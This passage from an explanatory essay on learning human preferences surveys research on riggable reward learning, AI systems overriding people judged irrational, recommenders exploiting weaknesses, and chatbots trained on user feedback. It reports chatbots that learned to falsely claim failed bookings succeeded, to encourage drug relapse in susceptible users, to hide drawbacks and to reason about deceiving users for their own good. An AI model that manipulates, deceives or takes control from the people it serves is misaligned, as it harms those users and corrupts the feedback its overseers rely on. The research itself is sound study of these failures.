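- In a riggable process, the system's actions can change the average of the reward functions it expects to end up with. Maya's case is riggable, since the neutral question leads to "play" half the time and the leading question always does.
- In an unriggable process, this average is the same whatever the system does, at every point in the history. Individual answers can still change the system's conclusion, but it can't push the conclusion in a direction it has chosen.
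- In an uninfluenceable process, the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the system can't alter. Its actions determine how much it finds out about them.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

Besides encouraging leading questions, riggable learning can make a system choose an action that is worse under every reward function it considers. Suppose the question about mistakes upsets Maya, which lowers the score by 1 point under both reward functions. The system could book the same outings without asking, but its rule would then leave work and play equally likely, so its expected score would be 5. If it asks, its score is 10 − 1 = 9. It therefore asks, even though Maya spends the weekend the same way and is 1 point worse off whether she values work or play.

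The system may also avoid learning. Suppose it can ask only the neutral question and can already predict with certainty that Maya would say "work". Asking would earn it 4, whereas booking an outing without asking would earn it 5, so it doesn't ask.

Armstrong and colleagues produced both kinds of behaviour in a small simulation. A robot could collect money, for a reward of 10 if its proper career was banking, or a stethoscope, for a reward of 1 if its proper career was medicine. It learned which career was proper by asking a parent, and it lost 0.1 for each step it took. When the mother was certain to answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the robot went to ask the mother before taking the money. It ended with 9.5, whereas going straight to the money would have left it with 9.9. When both parents would have answered "doctor", it asked neither and took the money. It calculated its reward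 as 4.9, although the money was worth nothing by the answer either parent would have given.

They also prove that a system with an unriggable process never takes an action that is certain to be worse under all the reward functions it might learn. Any riggable process can lead to such actions if one suitably relabels the reward functions.

A program can still gain by manipulating an unriggable process, as Armstrong and colleagues illustrate with chess. A coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black, and its reward function is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the program can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded for a black win if it plays white and for a white win if it plays black. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the program swaps them, so the process is unriggable. The program still expects more reward if it swaps them,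 because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

Something similar can happen to Maya. Suppose she values work in deadline weeks and play in quiet weeks, and the two kinds of week are equally common. In deadline weeks her colleagues are all at the office, so the tennis courts are free and play is easy to arrange.

| | Deadline week (Maya values work) | Quiet week (Maya values play) |
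|---|---|---|
| System concludes "work" | earns 4 | earns 6 |
| System concludes "play" | earns 12 | earns 10 |

The system has to choose its wording before it knows which kind of week is coming. With a plain question, it earns 4 or 10, an average of 7. With a question so full of negatives that Maya always gives the opposite of the answer she means, it earns 12 or 6, an average of 9. The confusing question makes the system wrong about her every week, but the system hasn't rigged anything, because it still concludes "work" half the time and "play" half the time.

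Armstrong encountered a version of this problem in 2015. He considered requiring that no action change the probability a system expects to assign to each set of values, but found that the system could still gain by avoiding certain facts. If it expects to hear "the right goal is whichever one is harder", listening leaves the probability of each goal unchanged on average but guarantees that the system must pursue the harder one. Armstrong therefore strengthened the requirement to hold conditional on any fact as well, such as which goal is harder. In Maya's case, the stronger requirement would forbid the confusing question because, given the deadline, the wording changes what the system will conclude.

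The result that uninfluenceable processes are unriggable has a partial converse. If one allows a large enough set of possible worlds, then for every unriggable process one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same best behaviour. However, the constructed process may learn something nobody intended. Suppose each of the robot's two possible informants, the mother and the father, is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. If the robot accepts the first answer it hears, the process is unriggable. In the matching uninfluenceable process, when both parents favour banking, the "right" reward function is one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. In the simulation, the robot asked the father because he was nearer. If the mother's view was correct, the robot earned 2.45 on average,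 though by its own measure it earned 5.2.

Uninfluenceable learning would solve the problem with Maya's weekends if someone could build it. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a reward function written on paper in an envelope. If the system has to follow what someone wrote an hour ago, it can't change the message. If it has to follow whatever will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write the message itself. But if it has to follow what *would* have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the system on, forging the message no longer helps. Maya's system could likewise aim at the answer she would have given to the neutral question if the system had been absent. It could still ask the leading question, but only to learn what that answer would have been.

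This approach requires someone to decide in advance which question counts as neutral and who should ask it, and Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process can also be inaccurate. A system that always does the opposite of what Maya would have said is uninfluenceable, and so is one that ignores her completely. And if Maya has no settled view of her weekends, as people had none about foreign reporters, then her answer to a neutral question would depend on the question as much as on her.

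### Taking over from someone who makes mistakes

A system can also change what Maya does without changing her judgements. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use their planner-reward pairs to describe what they call overriding a person's reward function. Their examples range from manipulative advertising to drugs and coercive brain surgery.

In one thought experiment, a system can either leave a person alone or flip a switch that makes them do whatever best serves a reward function the system has picked. The person's policy covers every situation, so it describes their behaviour both before and after the switch is flipped. Three accounts fit this policy. The person may be rational throughout but want different things once the switch is on. They may want the same things as before but be forced by the system to act against those wants, which is the account most people would choose. Or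 the switch may have destroyed their rationality but, by luck, left them doing exactly what they now want.

Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding in terms of regret, in the technical sense. Given a planner-reward pair, a system overrides the person's reward function if it puts them in a situation where their behaviour earns far less reward under that function than the best behaviour would. The definition has no natural zero, so failing to cure someone's irrationality also counts as overriding. If Maya really wants to run, a system that lets her sleep when it could make her get up has overridden her reward function.

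Suppose Maya wants to run, but her own choices earn her only 6 out of a possible 10. A system that took over her mornings would get her the full 10. If she is instead sleeping in because she wants to, she is already getting 10, and a takeover would leave her with 0. The system has to weigh these possibilities by the probability it assigns to her being irrational.

| Probability that Maya is irrational | Value of leaving her alone | Value of taking over |
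|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.6 | 6 |
| 80% | 6.8 | 8 |

Taking over becomes the better option at about 71%. A remark from Maya such as "I'm hopeless in the mornings" could easily move the system from 60% to 80%. If the system can get her to say this with a leading question, and takes the answer at face value, its estimate of what it can achieve rises from 7.6 to 8, though the real value of taking over is still 6. It would then use her self-assessment as grounds to stop listening to her.

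Perfect rationality might not protect her either. Suppose she already gets the full 10, but the system gives a 1% probability to the account on which people genuinely want whatever it makes them want. If it could instil a want that it can satisfy to the value of 100, while reducing the satisfaction of her original wants by only 0.5, a takeover would have an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 ≈ 10.4, which is more than 10. The system can choose which want to instil, so it can look for one that gives a takeover the higher expected value. It doesn't need to gamble in this way when the person is irrational.

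Smitha Milli and colleagues had argued that a robot serving human preferences shouldn't blindly obey an irrational person. Armstrong and Mindermann call their own conclusion the darker side of that argument: the robot that served those preferences best "would take control away from an irrational human". They think the main things missing from their formalism are mental integrity and self-determination. Giving Maya a reward for running her own life could fill part of the gap. If this were worth more than 4 to her, the system should leave her alone even if it were certain that she was irrational. But the system would have to infer that number from the same choices and statements that are already hard to interpret.

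A brain operation is clearly different from a conversation, but the boundary is less clear for milder methods. Armstrong (2017) points out in *New circumstances, new values?* that almost everyone approves of a pleasant ten-minute talk with someone who disagrees with them, and almost everyone disapproves of brainwashing. An AI might be able to brainwash someone through such a talk. We can then learn little from people's approval of talking, because it may rest on their experience that ten minutes of talk can't rewrite anyone's goals. No experiment shows that an AI could do this in ten minutes.

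### A recommender that knows your weaknesses

A system can also exploit people's errors without changing the people. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) built a simple model of a video recommender to compare the effects of giving the system information about people's preferences and about their weaknesses.

The recommender chooses one of 1,000 random videos for a user each day, and scores a point if the user watches it to the end. Five numbers between 0 and 1 describe how each video relates to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five more describe tricks, such as cliffhangers. The user has ten matching numbers for their tastes and susceptibilities. If D is the squared distance between video and user on the five preference numbers, and T is the squared distance on the five tricks, then

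P(user watches to the end) = exp(−D − T)

The user's enjoyment depends only on the preferences. Watching a video is worth 10 − 100D to them, and whatever else they would have done is worth 0. Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 simulated users.

| Recommender | Videos watched to the end | Average reward to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Knows tastes and weaknesses, maximises viewing | about 77% | about −2.4 |
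| Chooses the video the user would most enjoy | about 46% | about +3 |

Among recommenders that maximised viewing, the one that started out knowing only users' tastes harmed them least, but it did more harm as it discovered their weaknesses. One that started out knowing their weaknesses did the most harm at first and less as it learned their tastes. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for an AI to learn values directly than to learn biases and use them to infer values from behaviour.

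These figures come from the model's equations, not from a real audience. A viewing rate of 77% implies that D + T is about 0.26. The model treats tastes and tricks symmetrically, so D is about 0.13, and a typical watched video is worth about −3 to the user. If Gorman and Armstrong had started the formula from 15 instead of 10, the same video would have been worth about +2. The negative sign therefore depends on their choice of constants, and with a high enough constant even the ranking of the recommenders would reverse, because people would gain just from watching more. The model does show that how much people watch is not a reliable measure of a recommender's value to them, since the recommender with the lower viewing rate served its users better.

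The model poses a problem for learning from self-assessments. A learner needs statements such as "I can never stop at a cliffhanger" to avoid mistaking a weakness for a taste, but the most harmful recommender had the same information from the start. The harm comes from the goal of maximising viewing, and a recommender that chose what Maya would enjoy could safely have this information. But Maya can't see a system's goal when she confides in it. Learning her values directly would require her to state them, which again raises the question of how far to believe her.

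### When the system changes what people want

So far Maya's wants have stayed fixed while the system distorted the evidence or exploited her errors. But suppose a month of outings really made her prefer play. Her judgement that she used to work too much would then be sincere and consistent with her current wants.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies such cases by letting a person's reward function change over time, partly in response to what the system does. In its main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a person called Bob. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each further exposure at +100. The total is −100 after one exposure, 0 after two and +100 after three, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it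 looks at least three steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose ratings count, of which five are enough to show the pattern.

| Whose ratings count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system converts Bob, because the later ratings outweigh the first |
| The person at the end | The system converts Bob at once, because his earlier view doesn't count |
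| The person at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one |
| The person right now, ignoring the future | The system offers clickbait, which pleases people briefly and then disappoints them |
| Every version of the person, who must all prefer the system's policy to inaction | The system often can't do anything |

Believing someone who says "that was a mistake" amounts to using the second rule. Bob the conspiracy theorist would say he had been wrong to avoid these videos, however neutrally one asked him. Carroll and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback also resembles this rule, since people usually rate an answer after reading it.

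The third rule corresponds to an obvious remedy for rigging, which is to finish learning the reward function before the system acts on it. This removes the direct incentive to change a person's judgement, but it also holds them back. If Maya adopts a healthier view of work next year, the system will go on serving the old one. The system can even push people away from the values it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to write, then keeps him at it when he wants to stop.

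Carroll and colleagues argue against treating only Bob's original judgement as legitimate, because the same mathematics can also describe influence that seems welcome. If the videos are replaced with exercise, which someone dreads before the first session and loves afterwards, most people would side with the later self. The numbers are the same in both stories, so they can't be used to tell the two apart. These are toy examples with known reward functions and a clear meaning for "inaction", so they prove that each rule can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues think that people manage to help one another acceptably without a general solution, and that AI systems may be able to as well.

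### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

An incentive in a model doesn't guarantee that training will produce a system that acts on it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its own conversations. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings.

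In one setting, simulated users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly if it admitted the failure. After training, it claimed that the booking had succeeded, or asked whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. In another setting, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as returning to a drug, and rated the chatbot well if it encouraged them. It learned to give this encouragement within a few rounds of training.

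In a third setting, which resembles the problem of self-assessment, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. If they tried it, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would try it. It had therefore partly caused their later approval, as in Bob's case. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

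Most real users probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers also included users who rated harmful encouragement badly. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else, so an average over all users would barely show the problem. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

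Williams and colleagues tried remedies that only partly worked. They used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety training hardly reduced the harmful encouragement, though it improved the test scores.

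When the researchers let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning in private, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, and it often described deceiving users for their own good. This resembles the reasoning a system uses to take over from someone it considers irrational. But the written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so it is weak evidence of anything like intent.

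The experiment shows that ordinary training can find and exploit a weakness in feedback without anyone intending it. It can't show how common the weakness is, because Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions for the simulated users. They mention one study with real people, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at persuading evaluators to accept wrong answers. They argue that the harmful cases require only a small minority of real users to give ratings like those of the simulated users.

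### Conversations people liked and later regretted

Some evidence suggests that such a minority exists. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the severe problems, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in technical ones.

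In some of these conversations, the chatbot confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship without asking what mattered to them. Some users asked it to write complete romantic messages and seem to have sent them word for word.

The researchers usually couldn't see what users did next, so they mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself. But some users came back and said they regretted sending a message the chatbot had written. They wrote "It wasn't me" or said they should have listened to their own intuition.

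In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a weakness of training on short-term preferences, or a robust human desire to defer. It may also partly reflect which users choose to rate conversations, or what these conversations were about. Still, the finding makes the assumption behind the simulated users more plausible, since training a system to maximise these ratings could lead it to produce more such conversations.

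It isn't clear whether training has actually had this effect. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, when Anthropic released new models. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to those models, because the mix of people who give feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. The study also doesn't show that Claude influenced anyone in order to get a better rating. A chatbot could produce the same conversations because it learned to be agreeable from the text it was trained on, or because some users pressed it until it agreed. Experiments on flattering chatbots show that agreement can change people's view of their own conduct, but they don't show where the agreement comes from either.

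A learner trained only on the thumbs-up would count a message as a success even if the user later regretted it. Training on the later verdict might correct this, but the system would then be trained to reduce regret. It could do that by writing messages that sound more like the user, or by persuading the user afterwards that the message was good.

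## Can further questions or other evidence correct a faulty self-assessment?

A learner that doubts something Maya has said about her own choices can ask her about it. If she calls Tuesday's cake a mistake, the learner can ask, "Did you mean that, or did you say it because your colleagues were listening?" This is a meta-question, a question about how far to trust another of her answers. The learner can also look for evidence elsewhere, such as in what she approves of, in her brain, or in how her choices turn out.

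### Asking whether the regret was sincere

The rule that stated regret is accurate is unreliable when, for example, someone is thanking a formal relative for a gift. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong suggests repairing the rule with meta-questions. Researchers would ask people whether their own or someone else's regret in a given situation is likely to be genuine, and assume the answers are correct. With answers about enough situations, the learner would have a detailed account of when to believe stated regret, and could rule out more planner-reward pairs.

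He raises an objection to this himself in a second post, also called *Normative assumptions*. People who mislead with one answer can do so again with the next. Someone who falsely says "I am not racist" can add that they were telling the truth. Having other people label the honest statements doesn't help much, because the learner then relies on the labellers' biases to assess the speakers' biases.

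Suppose Maya judges 75% of her lunches correctly, and the learner asks after each verdict whether she stands by it. If she stands by 90% of her correct verdicts and 50% of her wrong ones, the verdicts she stands by are correct 84% of the time, so asking helps. If she stands by 90% of both, they are still correct only 75% of the time. People in the choice-blindness experiments gave confident reasons for choices they had never made, so the learner can't rule out the second case. To tell the two cases apart, it would have to know which of her verdicts were wrong. It could ask her how often she defends a wrong verdict, but it would then have to decide whether to trust her answer.

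The questions might get easier at higher levels. A handful of rules could cover when Maya means what she says about the thousands of lunches she has eaten, but an error in one rule would affect every lunch it covers.

Armstrong suggests choosing some categories before collecting the answers. Researchers would first train a system to recognise important emotions and the stories people tell about themselves. It needn't be perfect at this, since people aren't either. It would then study many answers and ask its own questions, often using these categories. For example, it might ask Maya whether she felt ashamed of the cake or disappointed at breaking her plan.

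Armstrong admits that people still supply the labels, but argues that everything we train an AI on is a human answer of some sort, and that human feedback is more useful for some distinctions than for others. The evidence on self-knowledge supports the second claim, since people described the attributes behind their choices much better than the strength of the influences on them. But he offers no experiment showing that people label emotions well, and even a correctly labelled emotion can mislead. For example, someone who grew up among people who disapprove of dessert may feel real shame about eating a cake, even if it was well worth eating.

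### Letting every answer be wrong

In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Abram Demski responds to the regress by giving up the search for a level at which people's answers are reliable. His main example is how children learn a language. Adults make mistakes when they speak, and their corrections are sometimes wrong. Nobody can teach a child the complete rules of English grammar, because linguists are still working them out. Yet almost everyone learns to speak correctly and to notice their own slips. Demski thinks a machine could similarly learn what people ought to do from many kinds of feedback, each informative but fallible.

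A learner can treat a doubtful remark as what statisticians call virtual evidence, which shifts the odds by a set factor. Suppose Maya's remark "that was a mistake" triples the odds that a lunch was a mistake. If the learner previously put the chance at 50%, it now puts it at 75%. If it had good reason to put the chance at only 10%, it now puts it at 25%, and later evidence can lower the figure again. Demski prefers this method to one that sets the probability at 75% in both cases. Virtual evidence requires deciding only how strongly Maya's remark counts, not what the learner should believe after hearing it.

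This works badly if her errors all point the same way. Three remarks about one lunch would take the learner from 50% to 96% if their errors were independent. If Maya made all three in the evening, when she tends to be hard on herself, the learner should be much less sure. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski says that untangling systematic biases requires feedback that the system can reinterpret. The system should be able to discover, for example, that a person's feedback is worse just before lunch, and reconsider what it learned then. It should also consider several meanings for each remark, since people who call something weird often mean that it is unusual but sometimes mean that it is bad.

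A system that can revise its reading of feedback no longer has a fixed standard of success. Most machine learning needs one, a loss function that penalizes each error. If programmers can't write down what Maya values, they can have the system learn it, but then they have to specify how it should learn. If they have it learn that too, they have to specify how it should learn to learn. Demski wants a single system that learns at all of these levels at once and applies what it finds at one level to the others. For instance, a preference for simple explanations is useful at almost every level, though he agrees with Armstrong that simplicity isn't enough.

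Demski also wants people to be able to correct how the system reached a conclusion. Maya could tell it never to count an answer it got by asking a leading question, even when the answer is true. The easiest way to build this is to add a supervising component that adjusts the rest of the system, but then nobody can correct the supervisor in the same way. He therefore wants the feedback to apply to the whole process.

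As a proof of concept, he sketches a design based on quantilizers. A quantilizer picks at random from the highest-scoring few per cent of a set of options that is thought to be fairly safe, so it never relies completely on its own scores. The system learns the scores, the safe options and the percentage using more quantilizers.

Nobody has shown that such a system would end up with the right interpretation of what people tell it. If a learner starts out convinced that Maya always means the opposite of what she says, it will take "You've misunderstood me" to mean that it has understood her, and further corrections will only make it more confident. Demski acknowledges a danger of this kind, and says the system must start out interpreting simple feedback in a trustworthy way. He also points out that a learner with the right prior beliefs can, in principle, learn without a fully reliable source.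 Armstrong and Mindermann would call those beliefs normative assumptions. Under Demski's proposal, the assumptions can be rough and people can improve them later, but the system still needs them.

People would also have to understand the system well enough to criticise its reasoning. They may manage this only in very simple cases, and the system would then have to work out how their criticism applies to harder ones.

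### Preferences inside a person's head

Armstrong took another approach in a 2019 research agenda, which he labelled version 0.9. In the podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (Future of Life Institute, 2019), he explains that both what people do and what they say can misrepresent their preferences. He proposes to look for preferences in people's mental models. He says that when we lie about what we want, we generally know it, because we are picturing something different from what we are saying.

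These models cover only a small part of the world. Someone planning a trip to the cinema may picture going with a friend and going alone, and prefer the first. Armstrong calls this a partial preference, because it compares two situations that differ in one respect and doesn't establish what the person would want in general. A person's models are facts about how their brain works, not only about how they behave, so the theorem about behaviour doesn't rule out learning from them. But Armstrong accepts that locating preferences in these models is still a normative assumption.

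Most of the time Maya isn't picturing anything relevant, so a learner would have to prompt her with hypothetical questions. Armstrong wants the questions to be short because a long conversation could create the preferences it was meant to reveal.

The learner then has to combine millions of partial preferences into a utility function, which here means the same as a reward function. Each preference has a weight, and in the simplest case the weights add up. Suppose taste favours cake with a weight of 3 and health favours fruit with a weight of 2, so cake scores higher by 1. Maya may also have a preference about her preferences, such as "I should care more about my health". If this is strong enough to raise the weight of health by 60%, to 3.2, fruit scores higher by 0.2. If it is a passing thought that adds only 20%, health counts for 2.4 and cake still scores higher. A higher-level preference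 therefore doesn't automatically override the others. Preferences about what kind of person to be follow a different rule by default, because Armstrong thinks they are more fragile and wants to avoid sacrificing any of them completely.

To prevent circularity, each higher-level judgement can change only the weights of judgements below it. This ensures that the calculation ends even if Maya decides in the evening to trust her morning judgements, and in the morning to trust her evening ones. The rule doesn't determine which of these judgements ranks higher, so if neither is clearly about the other, the designers have to choose.

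A more familiar remedy for conflicting judgements is to have the person revise them until they all agree, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Armstrong distrusts this remedy because agreement is easiest to reach with very few preferences. Someone who cared only about cake, for example, would have no conflicts to resolve. Armstrong thinks people risk losing more by giving up things they value than they would gain from consistency.

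He considers contradictory, changeable and manipulable preferences relatively easy to deal with in this way. Situations that a person has never pictured are harder. For example, if a dubious politician wins an election and starts acting like an autocrat, people may see a tyrant they should resist or a normal democratic result they should put up with. Both models partly fit, and people have no partial preference about the case itself.

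Critics of the agenda doubt that people's higher-level judgements are good enough for this purpose. People often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them, so adding levels of judgement could make the result worse. The agenda also gathers many separate answers and combines them afterwards, without a model of the whole person that could reveal which answers are out of character. Someone who has talked to Maya for years would know that she doesn't plan to give up cake when she says "I'll never eat cake again".

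The critics also compare the agenda to early work on image recognition, where engineers designed features by hand for years until large models with plenty of data and computing power did better. Armstrong's categories and rules for combining them may be similarly unnecessary. But the critics don't think that training a large model to predict people would solve the problem by itself. Such a model might describe Maya in terms of her organs, which could work well enough until doctors offered her an artificial heart. A system that had learned the human concept of health would probably approve of the operation, while one that had learned to preserve her organs would not. Everyone in this dispute agrees that the system needs some information about what people mean by wanting something, but they disagree about how much of it people have to write down.

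### Comparing what people do with what they approve of

In a comment on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), Sammy Martin proposes a method that needs less of this information. People's preferences influence both what they do and what they approve of, but different biases affect the two. For example, people are more impatient in their choices than in what they say they prefer. If a learner observes both, the differences between them probably come from bias, and what they have in common is more likely to reflect preference.

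Maya, for example, chooses cake at 73% of lunches, which gives log-odds of 1. Suppose that when an assistant proposes her lunch in the morning, she approves of cake over fruit only 38% of the time, which gives log-odds of −0.5. If β is 1 in both cases, something other than her taste for cake must account for the difference of 1.5, and at least three explanations fit.

| Reward gap, cake minus fruit | Error in both | Extra pull when choosing | Extra pull when approving | What Maya prefers |
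|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | fruit |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | cake |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 0 | cake |

In the top row, Maya has an impulse at the counter and judges calmly in the morning. In the middle row, she chooses what she likes, then disapproves of it in the morning because she thinks she ought to. In the bottom row, she has the impulse but has also picked up a groundless fear of sugar, which lowers the log-odds of cake by 1 both when she chooses and when she approves. Comparing the two sources shows how much they disagree, but not which one is wrong, and an error that affects both equally doesn't change the comparison.

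Adding more sources of the same kind doesn't remove this last problem. If a learner also uses what Maya recommends to friends and what she writes in her diary, it has four measurements but five unknowns (her preference and one error for each source). It has to assume something about at least one of the errors, for example that her diary is unbiased or that the four errors average to zero. Neither is a good assumption if the same fear of sugar affects all four sources.

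Martin accepts that researchers would still have to tell the system what counts as a bias, but expects them to need fewer examples. How many fewer is an open question. He suggests first training one system on behaviour and another on approval to see whether they reach different policies. Earlier researchers had combined several kinds of feedback to estimate a reward function more accurately, but he knew of no one who had used disagreements between them to identify biases.

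The phone experiments come close to what he has in mind, but the economists had to decide that the limits people set were right and their actual use was wrong. The method helps most when the disagreement is over something people already regard as irrelevant. If Maya approves of the same lunches whichever side of the counter they are on, but usually takes whatever is on the right, few people would object to calling the position effect a bias.

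### Two ways to play the same hand

If behaviour and statements both leave room for several explanations, it might help to look at the algorithm that produces them. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* uses a poker player called Alice to show how different algorithms can produce the same outputs while pursuing different goals. In a simplified version of the example, Alice matches Bob's bet when she could have raised it. One algorithm calculates that Bob probably has the better cards, and keeps the bet small to protect Alice's money. Another calculates that Alice has the better cards, and keeps the bet small to stay on good terms with Bob. Her bet is the same in both cases, but someone who could read the algorithm would see which calculation it made and could infer whether she wanted to win.

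To do this, an observer has to know what the parts of the algorithm represent. Suppose it contains the number 0.8. If this is Alice's estimate of her own chance of winning, she is being kind to Bob, and if it is her estimate of Bob's chance, she is being careful. The observer could deal her other hands and watch the number. If it rises when she gets an ace, it probably represents her own chance of winning. This inference assumes Alice more or less understands poker. If she had the card values backwards, a number that rose with her aces could be her estimate of Bob's chance. Even if the observer can see the whole algorithm, they have to assume some rationality to work out what Alice believes, and they need to know her beliefs to work out what she wants.

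Nobody can read the number directly from a real brain. The post suggests that brain scans could help, because they show to some extent how a brain handles particular concepts and images. Researchers can calibrate a scanner for cards by displaying an ace and recording the response, since they know which card they displayed. Calibrating for regret is harder, because researchers need examples of genuine regret and would mostly have to rely on people's reports to find them. The first of Armstrong's posts on normative assumptions mentions looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body as an alternative to meta-questions. Researchers could start with clear cases, such as someone who has just lost a week's wages by pressing the wrong button, and then look for the same signs in Maya. This would be useful evidence if doubtful cases of regret resemble clear ones in the brain, which they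 may not.

Another possible source of evidence is how the brain evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss treating apparent errors as a good use of limited thinking power in the conditions in which people evolved. For instance, a craving for sugar makes sense where food is scarce. They expect this approach to be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution. Maya doesn't want to leave as many descendants as possible, so a learner can't tell whether she wants to satisfy her craving just from knowing why it evolved.

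How much these methods can achieve depends on whether biases and preferences are naturally distinct. Armstrong describes a hopeful and a pessimistic possibility. In the hopeful one, people label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", and the system generalises correctly. It can then interpret and learn most of the rest from psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedia articles in which people discuss one another's wants and mistakes. In the pessimistic one, the brain uses many of the same mechanisms for both biases and preferences. Disgust, for example, plays a part in some people's moral views about purity. Some biases may then resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases, and the system will misclassify cases as soon as it moves beyond the labelled examples.

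Reading more wouldn't help in the pessimistic case, however intelligent the system was. A psychology paper on self-control is written for readers who already know roughly what it is to want something. To a system without that knowledge, the paper is just more human behaviour to predict. People can understand the paper because they interpret others partly by imagining themselves in their place. A system could try to copy this ability from a human brain, but it would first have to find it, and the ability may be as hard to separate from the rest of what the brain does as preferences are.

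Language models have learned from a lot of such writing, so their performance is some evidence about which possibility is closer to the truth. The model that Horter and colleagues used as a judge recognised most kinds of bias reliably but did badly on a few. This favours the hopeful view, at least for biases that textbooks describe and questions that have correct answers.

### Judging a choice after seeing its consequences

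People may judge their choices better after seeing the results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this idea to train chatbots that give advice. In ordinary training, people rate an answer before they know whether the advice was good, so a chatbot can earn high ratings by raising false hopes. Liang and colleagues instead collected ratings after a language model had simulated what the user would do next and how it would turn out.

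In the main test, a chatbot helped a user choose among three products. The chatbot could see all the products' features, but the user had to ask about them. The user had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Buying nothing was worth 0 to the user, and buying an unsuitable product was worth −1. Buying a suitable product was worth the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price the user paid, so the best possible result was 1.

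The researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. A larger model simulated the users, their ratings and the outcomes. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the advice fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained on later ratings correctly said that none of the televisions had it.

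Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. The participants questioned a chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could keep or return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | Real value to user | Regret |
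|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a learner with only those would have scored the two chatbots as equally good. The second ratings clearly showed which one had served people better. This is strong evidence that the timing of a judgement matters. The ratings came from real people, although the chatbots had learned from simulated people.

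The method works because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. If the chatbot describes a 4K television as 8K, the simulated buyer still unpacks a 4K television. The simulator may be wrong about how a purchase will turn out, but the chatbot can't bias those errors in its favour by lying.

The chatbot can still influence how the rater judges the outcome, because the rater remembers the conversation. Suppose the chatbot truthfully tells Maya that a television is only 4K, then persuades her that 8K was a silly thing to want. She buys the television, sees what she expected, and gives it 5 out of 5. The mathematical argument for the method assumes that people's preferences stay the same, so it doesn't cover this case.

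The participants also didn't have to work out what they wanted, because the researchers had given them a requirement. Their mistakes were about facts, like those of the gym members who overestimated how often they would go. Hindsight is well suited to correcting such mistakes. It would let Maya see that cake makes her sleepy at three o'clock, but she would still have to decide whether the cake was worth it. Liang and colleagues also mention that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that develop through many stages over a long time, such as those of choosing a career.

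Using a language model to play the users adds an assumption about how rational people are. If the simulated buyers are more careful than real ones, they will recognize exaggerations that would fool real buyers. The exaggerations will then do no harm in the simulation, so the chatbot won't learn to stop making them. The results with real participants suggest that this wasn't a serious problem for shopping advice, but they can't show whether the same model would play someone who is tempted or ashamed equally well.

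### Training people to answer as the learner expects

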